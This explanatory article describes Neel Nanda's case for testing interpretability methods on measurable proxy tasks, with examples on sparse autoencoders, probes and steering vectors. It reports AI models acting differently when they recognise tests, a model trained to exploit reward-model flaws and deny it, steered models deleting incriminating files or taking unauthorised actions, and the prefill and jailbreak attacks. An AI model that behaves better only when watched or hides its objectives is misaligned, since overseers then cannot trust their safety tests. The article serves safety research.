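# Neel Nanda's advice to ground interpretability research in proxy tasks with objective measures

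## What does Nanda advise, and what problem is the advice meant to solve?

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises researchers who study the inner workings of AI models to test their findings on a concrete task with a measurable result. Success on the task should be evidence of progress toward a larger safety goal. That goal usually concerns future models, and nobody can test it directly today.

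Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Developers make a language model by giving a flexible program enormous amounts of text and letting an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers in it until the outputs improve, so they don't know how the finished model works. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in those numbers and in the intermediate results the model computes with them. The field grew from a handful of people around 2020 to a few hundred by 2025. Nanda helped to build it, first under Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic and since 2023 at Google DeepMind.

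On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven co-authors published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and a companion piece on promising research areas. They announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now picked problems that matter for safety, using whatever method worked. They call the larger goal the North Star and the measurable task that stands in for it the proxy task. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when they recognise a test, a matching proxy task is to try to suppress that behaviour in a current model that already shows it.

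### Activations, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. When a model completes the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the information that leads to "Paris" must be somewhere in those lists. Researchers can read every number but don't know what the numbers mean. One useful starting point, which Nanda described on the podcast 80,000 Hours, is that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In a well-known case, Nanda and his collaborators found a single direction that represents refusing a request, and when they removed it, models complied with requests they would otherwise have refused.

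Researchers can read such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. They fit the probe to activations from examples they have already labelled. A probe fitted to harmful and harmless prompts can, for instance, flag a harmful request even when clever wording gets the model to comply.

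A steering vector is a direction that researchers use to change a model's behaviour. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and then add or subtract the difference while the model runs. Anthropic's researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, which weakened the model's tendency to treat safety tests as tests.

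Probes and steering vectors both require someone to know in advance which concept to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was meant to remove that requirement. Models seem to hold far more concepts than a layer has numbers by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a very large set, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is the approximation error. In one project that Nanda's team supervised, two junior researchers were studying false answers. Without being told to look for them, they found latents that became active on names the model had facts about, and others that became active on names it did not recognise.

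### Insights that are false, and insights that do not matter

Nanda's main complaint about interpretability research is that researchers easily fool themselves. Many explanations fit almost any observation inside a model, and a researcher who has thought of one tends to find results that support it. Nanda includes himself in this criticism. In a paper on how small networks learn a mathematical task, he and his co-authors found what looked like good evidence for their hypothesis, but follow-up work showed that they had got some things wrong.

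He gave 80,000 Hours another example from David Bau's research group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit apparently added a signal for Rome so strong that it overrode the old fact without deleting it. At first the fact seemed to have been replaced, because the model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But in later experiments, if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda still rates the group's paper highly. Anyone who used this method to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, however, would have been wrong to think the knowledge was deleted, and suppressed knowledge is easier to bring back than deleted knowledge.

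Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic whose thinking influenced Nanda's team, divides the trouble into two worries. One is that an insight may be illusory. His favourite example is the saliency map, a picture that is supposed to show which parts of an image led a classifier to its verdict. For a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the outline, the eye and the beak, which looks like just what a sensible classifier would use. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the same maps for a network with random weights, one that had never learned anything, and the maps looked just as convincing. The technique may have been doing little more than finding edges. (Marks adds a caveat: a colleague told him of researchers who used saliency maps to discover that some of their images had the labels written inside them, so the method may have its uses.)

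The random network is a good control, and researchers have since applied it elsewhere. Marks and two collaborators trained SAEs on a small language model after scrambling its weights. He reported that the resulting latents were mostly uninteresting, in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate by Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). SAEs thus passed a check that saliency maps had failed. But people tend to invent such controls after a doubtful claim has already spread, and each new kind of claim needs new controls.

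Marks's other worry is that an insight may be true but unimportant. He imagines someone discovering that a rounding quirk makes a model represent the words "tough luck" with numbers 1.00001 times too large. Nobody would know how to use this discovery, and more work would not change that. The problem is harder when the goal is ambitious and distant. Neuroscientists have long hoped that their discoveries would lead to a truth serum, but to Marks's knowledge they have yet to produce one that works better than alcohol. An outsider cannot tell whether they need a few more insights or are still far from succeeding. Interpretability researchers who promise to detect deception in advanced AI are in a similar position.

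A related problem is "streetlight" research, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth accuses most AI safety researchers of this, saying they work on easy problems and neglect those likely to decide the outcome. Nanda describes something similar in his own team's early work on SAEs. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he recalled that the team had a mediocre measure of how well an SAE rebuilt a model's activations, and that they tried to improve it because it was a number. He does not think he learned much in those six months.

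### From downstream applications to proxy tasks

Marks proposes testing interpretability methods on downstream applications, which he defines as tasks whose goals make no reference to interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "Find the circuit for this behaviour", meaning the set of internal components that produce it, does not, because by definition only an interpretability method could succeed at it. Researchers should then show that their method does better on the task than simpler methods, such as just instructing the model to be honest. An illusory insight ought to fail when someone tries to use it, while an insight that solves a problem nobody else can solve is at least useful for something, even if it is a toy problem.

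Nanda's proxy task is nearly the same idea as a downstream task, and the Google DeepMind team acknowledges the influence. It gives two reasons for the new name. First, the team thinks downstream tasks are good at showing that an insight is true but less good at showing that it is important, so each task should be paired with a North Star that ties it to the safety of future AI. Second, the word "proxy" is meant to remind researchers that the task is a substitute. A researcher who treats it as a benchmark and raises the score by any means may lose the connection with the real goal.

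Pairing a North Star with a proxy task requires a good deal of judgement. Researchers can measure whether a method works on the proxy task, but whether results on that task are informative about future models is open to argument. Because a proxy task is by design something they can try today, researchers can still end up choosing problems that are easy to study over ones that matter. The North Star gives them a reason to choose one feasible task over another.

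### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda used to hold nearly the opposite view. When he entered the field, Olah's group had found units in image models that responded to curves, and one that responded to anything related to Donald Trump. Nanda reverse-engineered a small model that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, a method he had not expected. It seemed possible that patient work of this kind would eventually explain everything important in a large model.

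In an early 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Nanda compared interpretability research to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, and held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding what a system computes. He hoped that people might one day fully reverse-engineer a model at the level of GPT-5, most likely with other AI systems doing much of the work. He also warned that "it can be a mistake to be too goal-directed" in basic science, and some of his critics now make a similar point to him.

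In a public debate with Greenblatt and others in December 2023, Nanda agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. Much of the debate was about how complete an explanation has to be. Researchers can test completeness by replacing part of a model with a simple program that does what the explanation says, then measuring how much of that part's contribution to predicting text remains. The best example Nanda could offer was a single component of GPT-2 Small, a very small model by the standards of the time. The component discourages the model from repeating earlier words, and the explanation accounted for 77% of its effect, or 30 to 40% in a stricter version of the test.

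His opponents thought this far too low. They roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that left out more than about 2% of its performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous could be in the missing part. Nanda found the point compelling, though he suspected that the difference between the two models lay in a few crucial places. He said he would be notably less optimistic if 99% really was the requirement. In the same debate, his opponents also gave an early form of his later advice. They said a line of research should have either a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or some empirical grounding, and that the easiest grounding is to be useful for some task.

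Nanda had completed this change by the time of an interview that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025. He summed it up as a move "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious programme could go, but that it had not gone far enough. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and he did not expect any other method to do so either. Wiblin, the interviewer, described the shift as one from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. Nanda had also come to prefer papers that tackle real tasks. If a team with a new technique found a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, he was prepared to believe that the technique had some merit, even if the team had missed some details.

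### Why the team pivoted

Changes in the models partly explain why Nanda gives this advice now. The Google DeepMind team points out that recent systems show behaviours that safety researchers had discussed for years but could hardly study, including signs of scheming, gaming the training signal and recognising tests. Before 2025, there were only minor instances of a model acting on its recognition of a test. Researchers have also become better at making model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted property. Because researchers know the property in advance, they can check whether a method finds it. In 2021, it would have been hard to devise a proxy task for detecting hidden goals.

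The other part is disappointment with reverse-engineering. The team lists several obstacles that have not gone away:

- SAEs leave a substantial approximation error. When researchers build larger ones, these pick up new concepts that were previously in the error, which suggests that the remainder contains real information and not just noise.
- Models repair themselves. If a researcher switches off one component to see what it does, others may compensate, and the experiment then gives a misleading picture of the component's role.
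- Models increasingly work in long agentic runs, in which they write out their reasoning, call other software and respond to what comes back. The behaviour of interest is then spread over thousands of steps, with an element of chance at each, while most existing techniques suit a single step.

Daniel Tan, who explains his similar move in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, particularly stresses the last of these. He thinks researchers who examine a single network are studying one part of systems that increasingly differ from a single network.

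The team thinks a model contains some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Nanda gives the example of asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but it may also favour "basketball" because the question contains the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. Past successes came from studying the legible structure, and the team is content to leave much of the rest unexplained.

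These obstacles do not prove that full understanding is impossible, and the team does not claim they do. It says it cannot rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment. It denies that such work is useless or should stop, and treats it as one bet among several. But it judges that the next researcher choosing what to work on is more likely to have an impact with safety-relevant tasks on modern models. Its members disagree about how much room to leave for curiosity. The team also argues that ambitious reverse-engineering should have to show results on tasks too, and that a lower approximation error should not count as success. It expects this view to be controversial.

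### Earlier and parallel advocates

Nanda's team names nine people who made many of these points before he did. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had written a series of posts urging interpretability researchers to think like engineers, and he gave three reasons on the AXRP podcast in May 2023. First, powerful AI might arrive soon, so people should be working on usable tools. Second, most interpretability work in the safety community aimed at basic understanding, so a push toward applications would restore some balance. Third, applications show progress directly, while exploration alone shows it only indirectly. Casper wanted a mixture of the two kinds of work, as Nanda now does, and his third reason is essentially the case for proxy tasks.

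University researchers Orgad, Barez and colleagues have since made a similar argument in a 2026 position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability by whether its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They grade work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. They partly blame the field's incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a novel method without any application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

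Orgad and colleagues cite Nanda's team among those calling for demonstrable results, so their agreement with him is not entirely independent. Their aims are also broader than his. They give as much weight to a doctor who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs as to a developer worried about deception, and they don't ask for a North Star concerning future AI. Like Nanda, they leave room for exploratory work that doesn't lead to a recommended action, and they give examples of such work that later researchers turned into practical methods for editing what a model has learned.

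## How does a researcher choose a proxy task and work with it?

A project that begins with a goal has three steps. The researcher first states a theory of change, an account of how the work could help advanced AI turn out well. They then pick one problem that the account depends on, called the North Star. Last, they turn it into a proxy task for a current model. Google DeepMind gives the example of catching an AI that schemes against its developers. One North Star for this is identifying the hidden goals of powerful future systems. A matching task is to train a model with a known goal and see whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it. Another North Star is detecting deception in future systems, and a matching task is to catch today's models lying in ordinary use, for instance about having faked a software test. The theory of change usually stays fixed during a project, while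 the researcher may refine the North Star and the task.

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had moved toward the North Star. If not, you need another task. The team doesn't count a lower approximation error as success because it can't see which North Star that would bring closer. Lie detection is a borderline case because researchers first have to find natural examples and give decent reasons to think the model was being deceptive. The team says it would be reasonable to put off working on the problem until someone has better examples.

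### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's full worked example is stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. The theory of change is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are, meaning how reliably they behave as intended, and can't if the models behave differently in tests.

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Google DeepMind team, the measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0% because the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and that interpretability researchers fixed the tests.

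Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's safety tests, supports the outline of this story, with qualifications. Both figures come from a set of 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody is keeping logs. The researchers tried 14 vectors, ten taken from SAE latents related to topics like fiction and simulation, and four made from pairs of contrasting prompts. Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most of them either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1 and 5% or didn't raise it at all, and the highest rate was 8 to 9%. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. The 8% is therefore the top of a range and a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave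 in real use.

The effect also depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4), unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

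Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor did without steering. Anthropic took this as a sign that much of the improvement was genuine. It also pointed out that the results don't require strategic deception as an explanation, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The evidence does not establish Google DeepMind's claim that the model was deliberately trying to pass.

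The Google DeepMind team also mentions a confounder in a footnote. Sonnet 4.5 might never misbehave in real use, but the vector for "this is a test" might also contain something about good conduct. Subtracting the vector would then create the bad behaviour that it seems to uncover. The team doubts that this happened, and Anthropic has some evidence against it. Steering with ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone was not enough to cause them. The contrasting prompts also didn't mention good or bad behaviour. For example, one pair announced a fictional scenario and a real one.

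Anthropic also looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, four of the latents predicted which ones were misaligned, though only slightly better than chance. This suggests that these latents play a small part in the model's natural behaviour. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out the confounder. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies this, and Anthropic concedes that the steering may simply have impaired the model's thinking.

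### The same method on later models

A North Star about future models becomes partly testable as those models arrive, and Anthropic repeated the experiment several times in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that model's February system card, which reports that steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic offered two readings, the first being that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would be just as wary in real use, and steering removes a protection it normally has.

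In April, Anthropic used three vectors on Claude Mythos Preview: one for recognising tests, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. It compared them with control vectors made from harmless pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, again mostly as help with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate stayed below that of the unsteered Opus 4.6. The same vectors had a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important facts in Claude Opus 4.7, though Anthropic still called the effect modest. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

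So the method also worked on stronger models, at least in making them talk less about tests. Its effects on their behaviour were small, perhaps because these models act much the same whether or not they suspect a test, or perhaps because steering left much of their awareness in place. According to thezvi's summary of the Opus 4.6 results, steering reduced what the model said about being tested but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness.

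Anthropic has since added another kind of check, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator reads plain-language descriptions of the model's activations and looks for thoughts that the model did not express. It found cases in which the model thought its surroundings were fake. In some of these the model behaved well anyway, and in others it took an unauthorised action. Such descriptions can suggest that a model suspects a test, but they do not show what it would have done without that suspicion.

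cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the next system card leaves this question almost untouched. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but hardly estimated how the model's behaviour changed. A simple experiment without access to the internals suggests that the change can now be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot prompt saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single honeypot. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the modest effects measured in the spring also hold for the newest models.

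### Problems that suit interpretability

Many tasks pass the team's test but give interpretability researchers no advantage. Marks's rule for finding tasks where they do have an advantage is to look for problems that people cannot readily detect from a model's inputs and outputs. If developers can see a fault, they can usually collect examples of it and train it away, so Marks doubts that a steering vector against flattery will beat ordinary training.

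Ordinary training works poorly when the people overseeing a model know too little to judge its work. For example, a model might write a program that cheats too subtly for any reviewer to spot, even though the model internally represents the fact that the program cheats. Better grading could not solve this problem, but a method that extracted this information from the model would help.

Training also works poorly when the available data can't separate the right behaviour from the wrong one. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Marks and his colleagues built a version of this problem from short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They identified the concepts the classifier was using and removed the irrelevant ones.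 The classifier then recognised professions, even though the method had never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the Google DeepMind team, took on a more general version. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failed ideas, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. They later applied the technique to models that become broadly misaligned as a side effect of learning to write insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they were up to ten times less misaligned than with ordinary training.

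Researchers can follow Marks's rule and still measure their results, even though a problem that nobody can see in a model's behaviour is hard to score. In the biographies example, they can set aside biographies of male nurses and female professors to grade the classifier, as long as the method never uses them. Google DeepMind suggests a similar restriction for studying superhuman AI, in which researchers are not allowed to read the model's outputs themselves and can only show them to a weaker model.

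Evaluation awareness fits the rule fairly well. Models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to apply the obvious remedy of writing more realistic tests. Marks still advises people with a practical problem to try better data before interpretability, and the Google DeepMind team also wants researchers to start with the simplest methods.

### The auditing game

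Some researchers worry that measurable tasks are too narrow to capture understanding, which is the goal of interpretability. The Google DeepMind team answers with an experiment from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and deny doing so. The finished model had odd, seemingly unrelated habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in an unusual style. They all came from one objective, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would rate highly.

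Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. To win, a team had to explain the model's habits as well as identify them, so the game tests understanding and still has a right answer.

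The game's weak point is its training data, which contained a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to what Google DeepMind calls "a fancy semantic search". A model that developed a hidden goal by accident would probably not come with documents describing it, and the team is very unsure whether those solutions would work on such a model. The game is also weak evidence for interpretability. Marks notes that some purely behavioural techniques worked well too, and that his group did not show that looking inside the model was the most effective way to win.

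Researchers can test their understanding on a smaller scale by making a prediction that could turn out false. For example, someone who thinks they know why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that should stop the deception, and then try it.

### Exploring first, finding the task later

Many projects start from curiosity, without a task. For these, the team advises starting in a setting where useful discoveries are likely, such as real cases of deception or models that reason at length before answering. The team excludes toy models, tiny language models and model organisms, because open-ended exploration of them can easily turn up quirks that don't generalise.

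The researcher first sets a time limit, then follows their curiosity. The team aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and allows more when experiments take longer. Every few days, the researcher should stop to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that could confirm what they have found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they move on or allow themselves a single time-limited extension.

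The confirmation should rest on more than interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher might report that an SAE latent has a causal role and appears to represent evaluation awareness. The team would be more convinced if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts led the model to blackmail people more often.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a reasoning model, which has had further training to work through problems step by step. They took text written by the reasoning model and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two models' predictions differed at each token (a word or part of a word). The divergence is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as they disagree.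 It was small at almost every token. The main exceptions were at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider.

When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait" and let it continue, it backtracked reasonably well. They guessed that it already had the skill but was bad at judging when to use it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector pushed the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Google DeepMind's companion piece on research areas summarizes the finding as reasoning models learning when to use reasoning skills that base models already have.

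Anyone can check how many problems the hybrid solves without accepting a theory about activations. But Venhoff and Arcuschin devised this task after forming their hypothesis. The team allows that, although it lets researchers pick a task that their idea is bound to pass. The project on names that a model does or does not recognise shows the risk. Steering with the latents from that project made the model invent answers when it should have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. Many vectors could disrupt a model's "I don't know", so this result alone is weak evidence. The team finds it interesting because the search for the latents did not involve refusals to answer.

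A middle course is to adopt a tentative task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, looking for strange behaviour and evaluation awareness. It found some of each, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The work had been much less productive before the team had a North Star in mind. Lindsey's group works more loosely. Its experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which is the team's main example of a focused project, was exploratory in practice and began with someone wondering what steering would do.

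### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The team tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy by asking how someone could do well on it without getting closer to the goal, what it misses, and what happens on different data. If the task no longer tracks the North Star, researchers should change or replace it.

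A critic objected in June 2026 that this does not explain how anyone would notice the drift, or who should check for it and when. The objection is fair, and evaluation awareness gives an example of what such drift could look like. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that some vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. A researcher who measured only the mentions would have counted all these vectors as successes, though some may have stopped the mentions without changing whether the model believed it was being tested. Lindsey's group optimised for suppressing awareness and deliberately did not optimise for the rate of misbehaviour, which could then serve as an independent check. Keeping one measure out of the optimisation partly answers the critic, but it requires a second measure, and the researcher still has to decide which to trust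 when the two disagree.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), another critic worries about tools that answer questions about a model's activations in plain language. Such a tool may be useful without explaining any mechanism, and it may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The critic wants researchers who take the pragmatic approach to be honest about which score they are trying to improve, but doesn't reject the approach itself.

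Preferring measurable tasks can also create a streetlight effect, where researchers study what is easy to measure instead of what is important. When the best available proxies are very poor, the team usually recommends waiting until models have advanced, including for research on models that reason in vectors instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but nobody knows which of today's versions resemble future ones. Waiting avoids wasted work, but researchers then put off an important problem because they cannot yet measure progress on it. One commenter on the post suggested an exception for people who can explain both why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worthwhile without one. Another defended looking where progress is easy to measure, because if the answer is there, researchers will find it sooner.

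### Model organisms or natural behaviour?

Researchers who accept the need for proxies still disagree about where to find them. In a comment on the post, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, one reader argued that model organisms will often be better proxies than problems found in current models. Unlike today's systems, future ones will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, but researchers can build some of these traits into a model now. The commenter gives the example of the prefill attack, in which a researcher forces a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The attack may work today only because models aren't watching for it. Researchers might learn more about future systems by training a model to know about the attack and testing whether it still works than from another success on an ordinary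 model.

One of the post's authors replied that a model organism is fine for testing something specific that researchers expect of future models. The author doubted that exploring one freely would teach people much that generalises, and preferred a good proxy in a real model, such as Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, because it is more realistic. The commenter largely agreed about exploration, but still thought that people developing new methods should work mostly on model organisms.

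In research on evaluation awareness, each kind of proxy makes up for a weakness in the other. Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the honeypots were real, so Anthropic could not rule out the confounder. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers then know how the model acts when it thinks nobody is testing it, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or produces something new.

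## What did tasks and simple baselines show about elaborate methods?

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without testing them on tasks. It tested them on tasks in early 2025 and soon decided to work mainly on other things.

The 2024 work relied on two measurements: the approximation error and the sparsity, meaning how few latents are active at once. People find it easier to interpret a handful of active latents than hundreds, but a handful carries less information, so the error grows. Training looks for the SAE that makes this sum as small as possible:

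‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on sparsity. A new SAE design counted as progress if it had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

The team found designs that did better on this measure and showed that SAEs still worked on very large models. But Google DeepMind says it could not tell what the improvement meant. An error of zero would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error would be good for. *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 commentary by a Stanford researcher who helped test SAEs, points out that the score also doesn't show whether the latents are the concepts the model uses, because quite different sets of latents can reach the same error at the same sparsity.

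Later evidence suggests the score was a poor guide to usefulness. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) built classifiers on eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs had reduced the error, but their classifiers were at best slightly more accurate, and the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

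In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Nanda's team reported how well SAEs did on a practical task, detecting harmful requests in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and these counted as harmful even when the trick worked.

The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them out of distribution on 3,850 others. The training examples included four jailbreaks, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text. The test examples came from other collections of prompts and included two new jailbreaks, as well as harmless prompts made to look harmful in new ways, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

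An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it gives a weight to every number in a layer's activations, so it can pick up many accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. If latents correspond to the model's concepts, a few of them, such as those for danger and violence, should be enough to recognise a harmful request, and the probe would have little room for accidental patterns. The researchers therefore expected dense probes to perform better on data similar to their training data and sparse probes to generalise better to unfamiliar data.

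The researchers measured success by the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test, where the researchers had expected them to have the advantage.

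The researchers suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half of the gap. They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on the out-of-distribution test they scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The SAEs were apparently discarding information that a probe needs to generalise.

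The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, since the researchers had used them to clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. After the researchers removed such differences, the dense probe could not learn them either.

Smith and colleagues also became less sure what their result meant. Perhaps their SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. But harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts. An SAE may also represent misleading cues as neatly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not make it more likely to use the real ones.

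### More datasets and a stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already has good methods. They used 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. Someone who instead trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test result will sometimes beat the baseline by luck.

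When training data were plentiful, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, hoping interpretable latents would help where a dense probe struggles. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. They also tested the probes on data of a different kind from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

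One latent that was active on mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. The latent depended heavily on the English words, although it had seemed to represent a concept.

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token of each prompt, and their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni's group did the same on 60 of its datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%.

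But the SAE probes could now use every token in the prompt, while the baseline still used only one. The researchers therefore built a probe without an SAE that also uses every token and learns how much weight to give each. Once they added it to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on limiting the baseline to one token.

Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this kept happening to them, although they wanted SAEs to do better. For example, they found through a punctuation latent that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space. They thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Then Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text to see what it responded to, and it also responded to punctuation.

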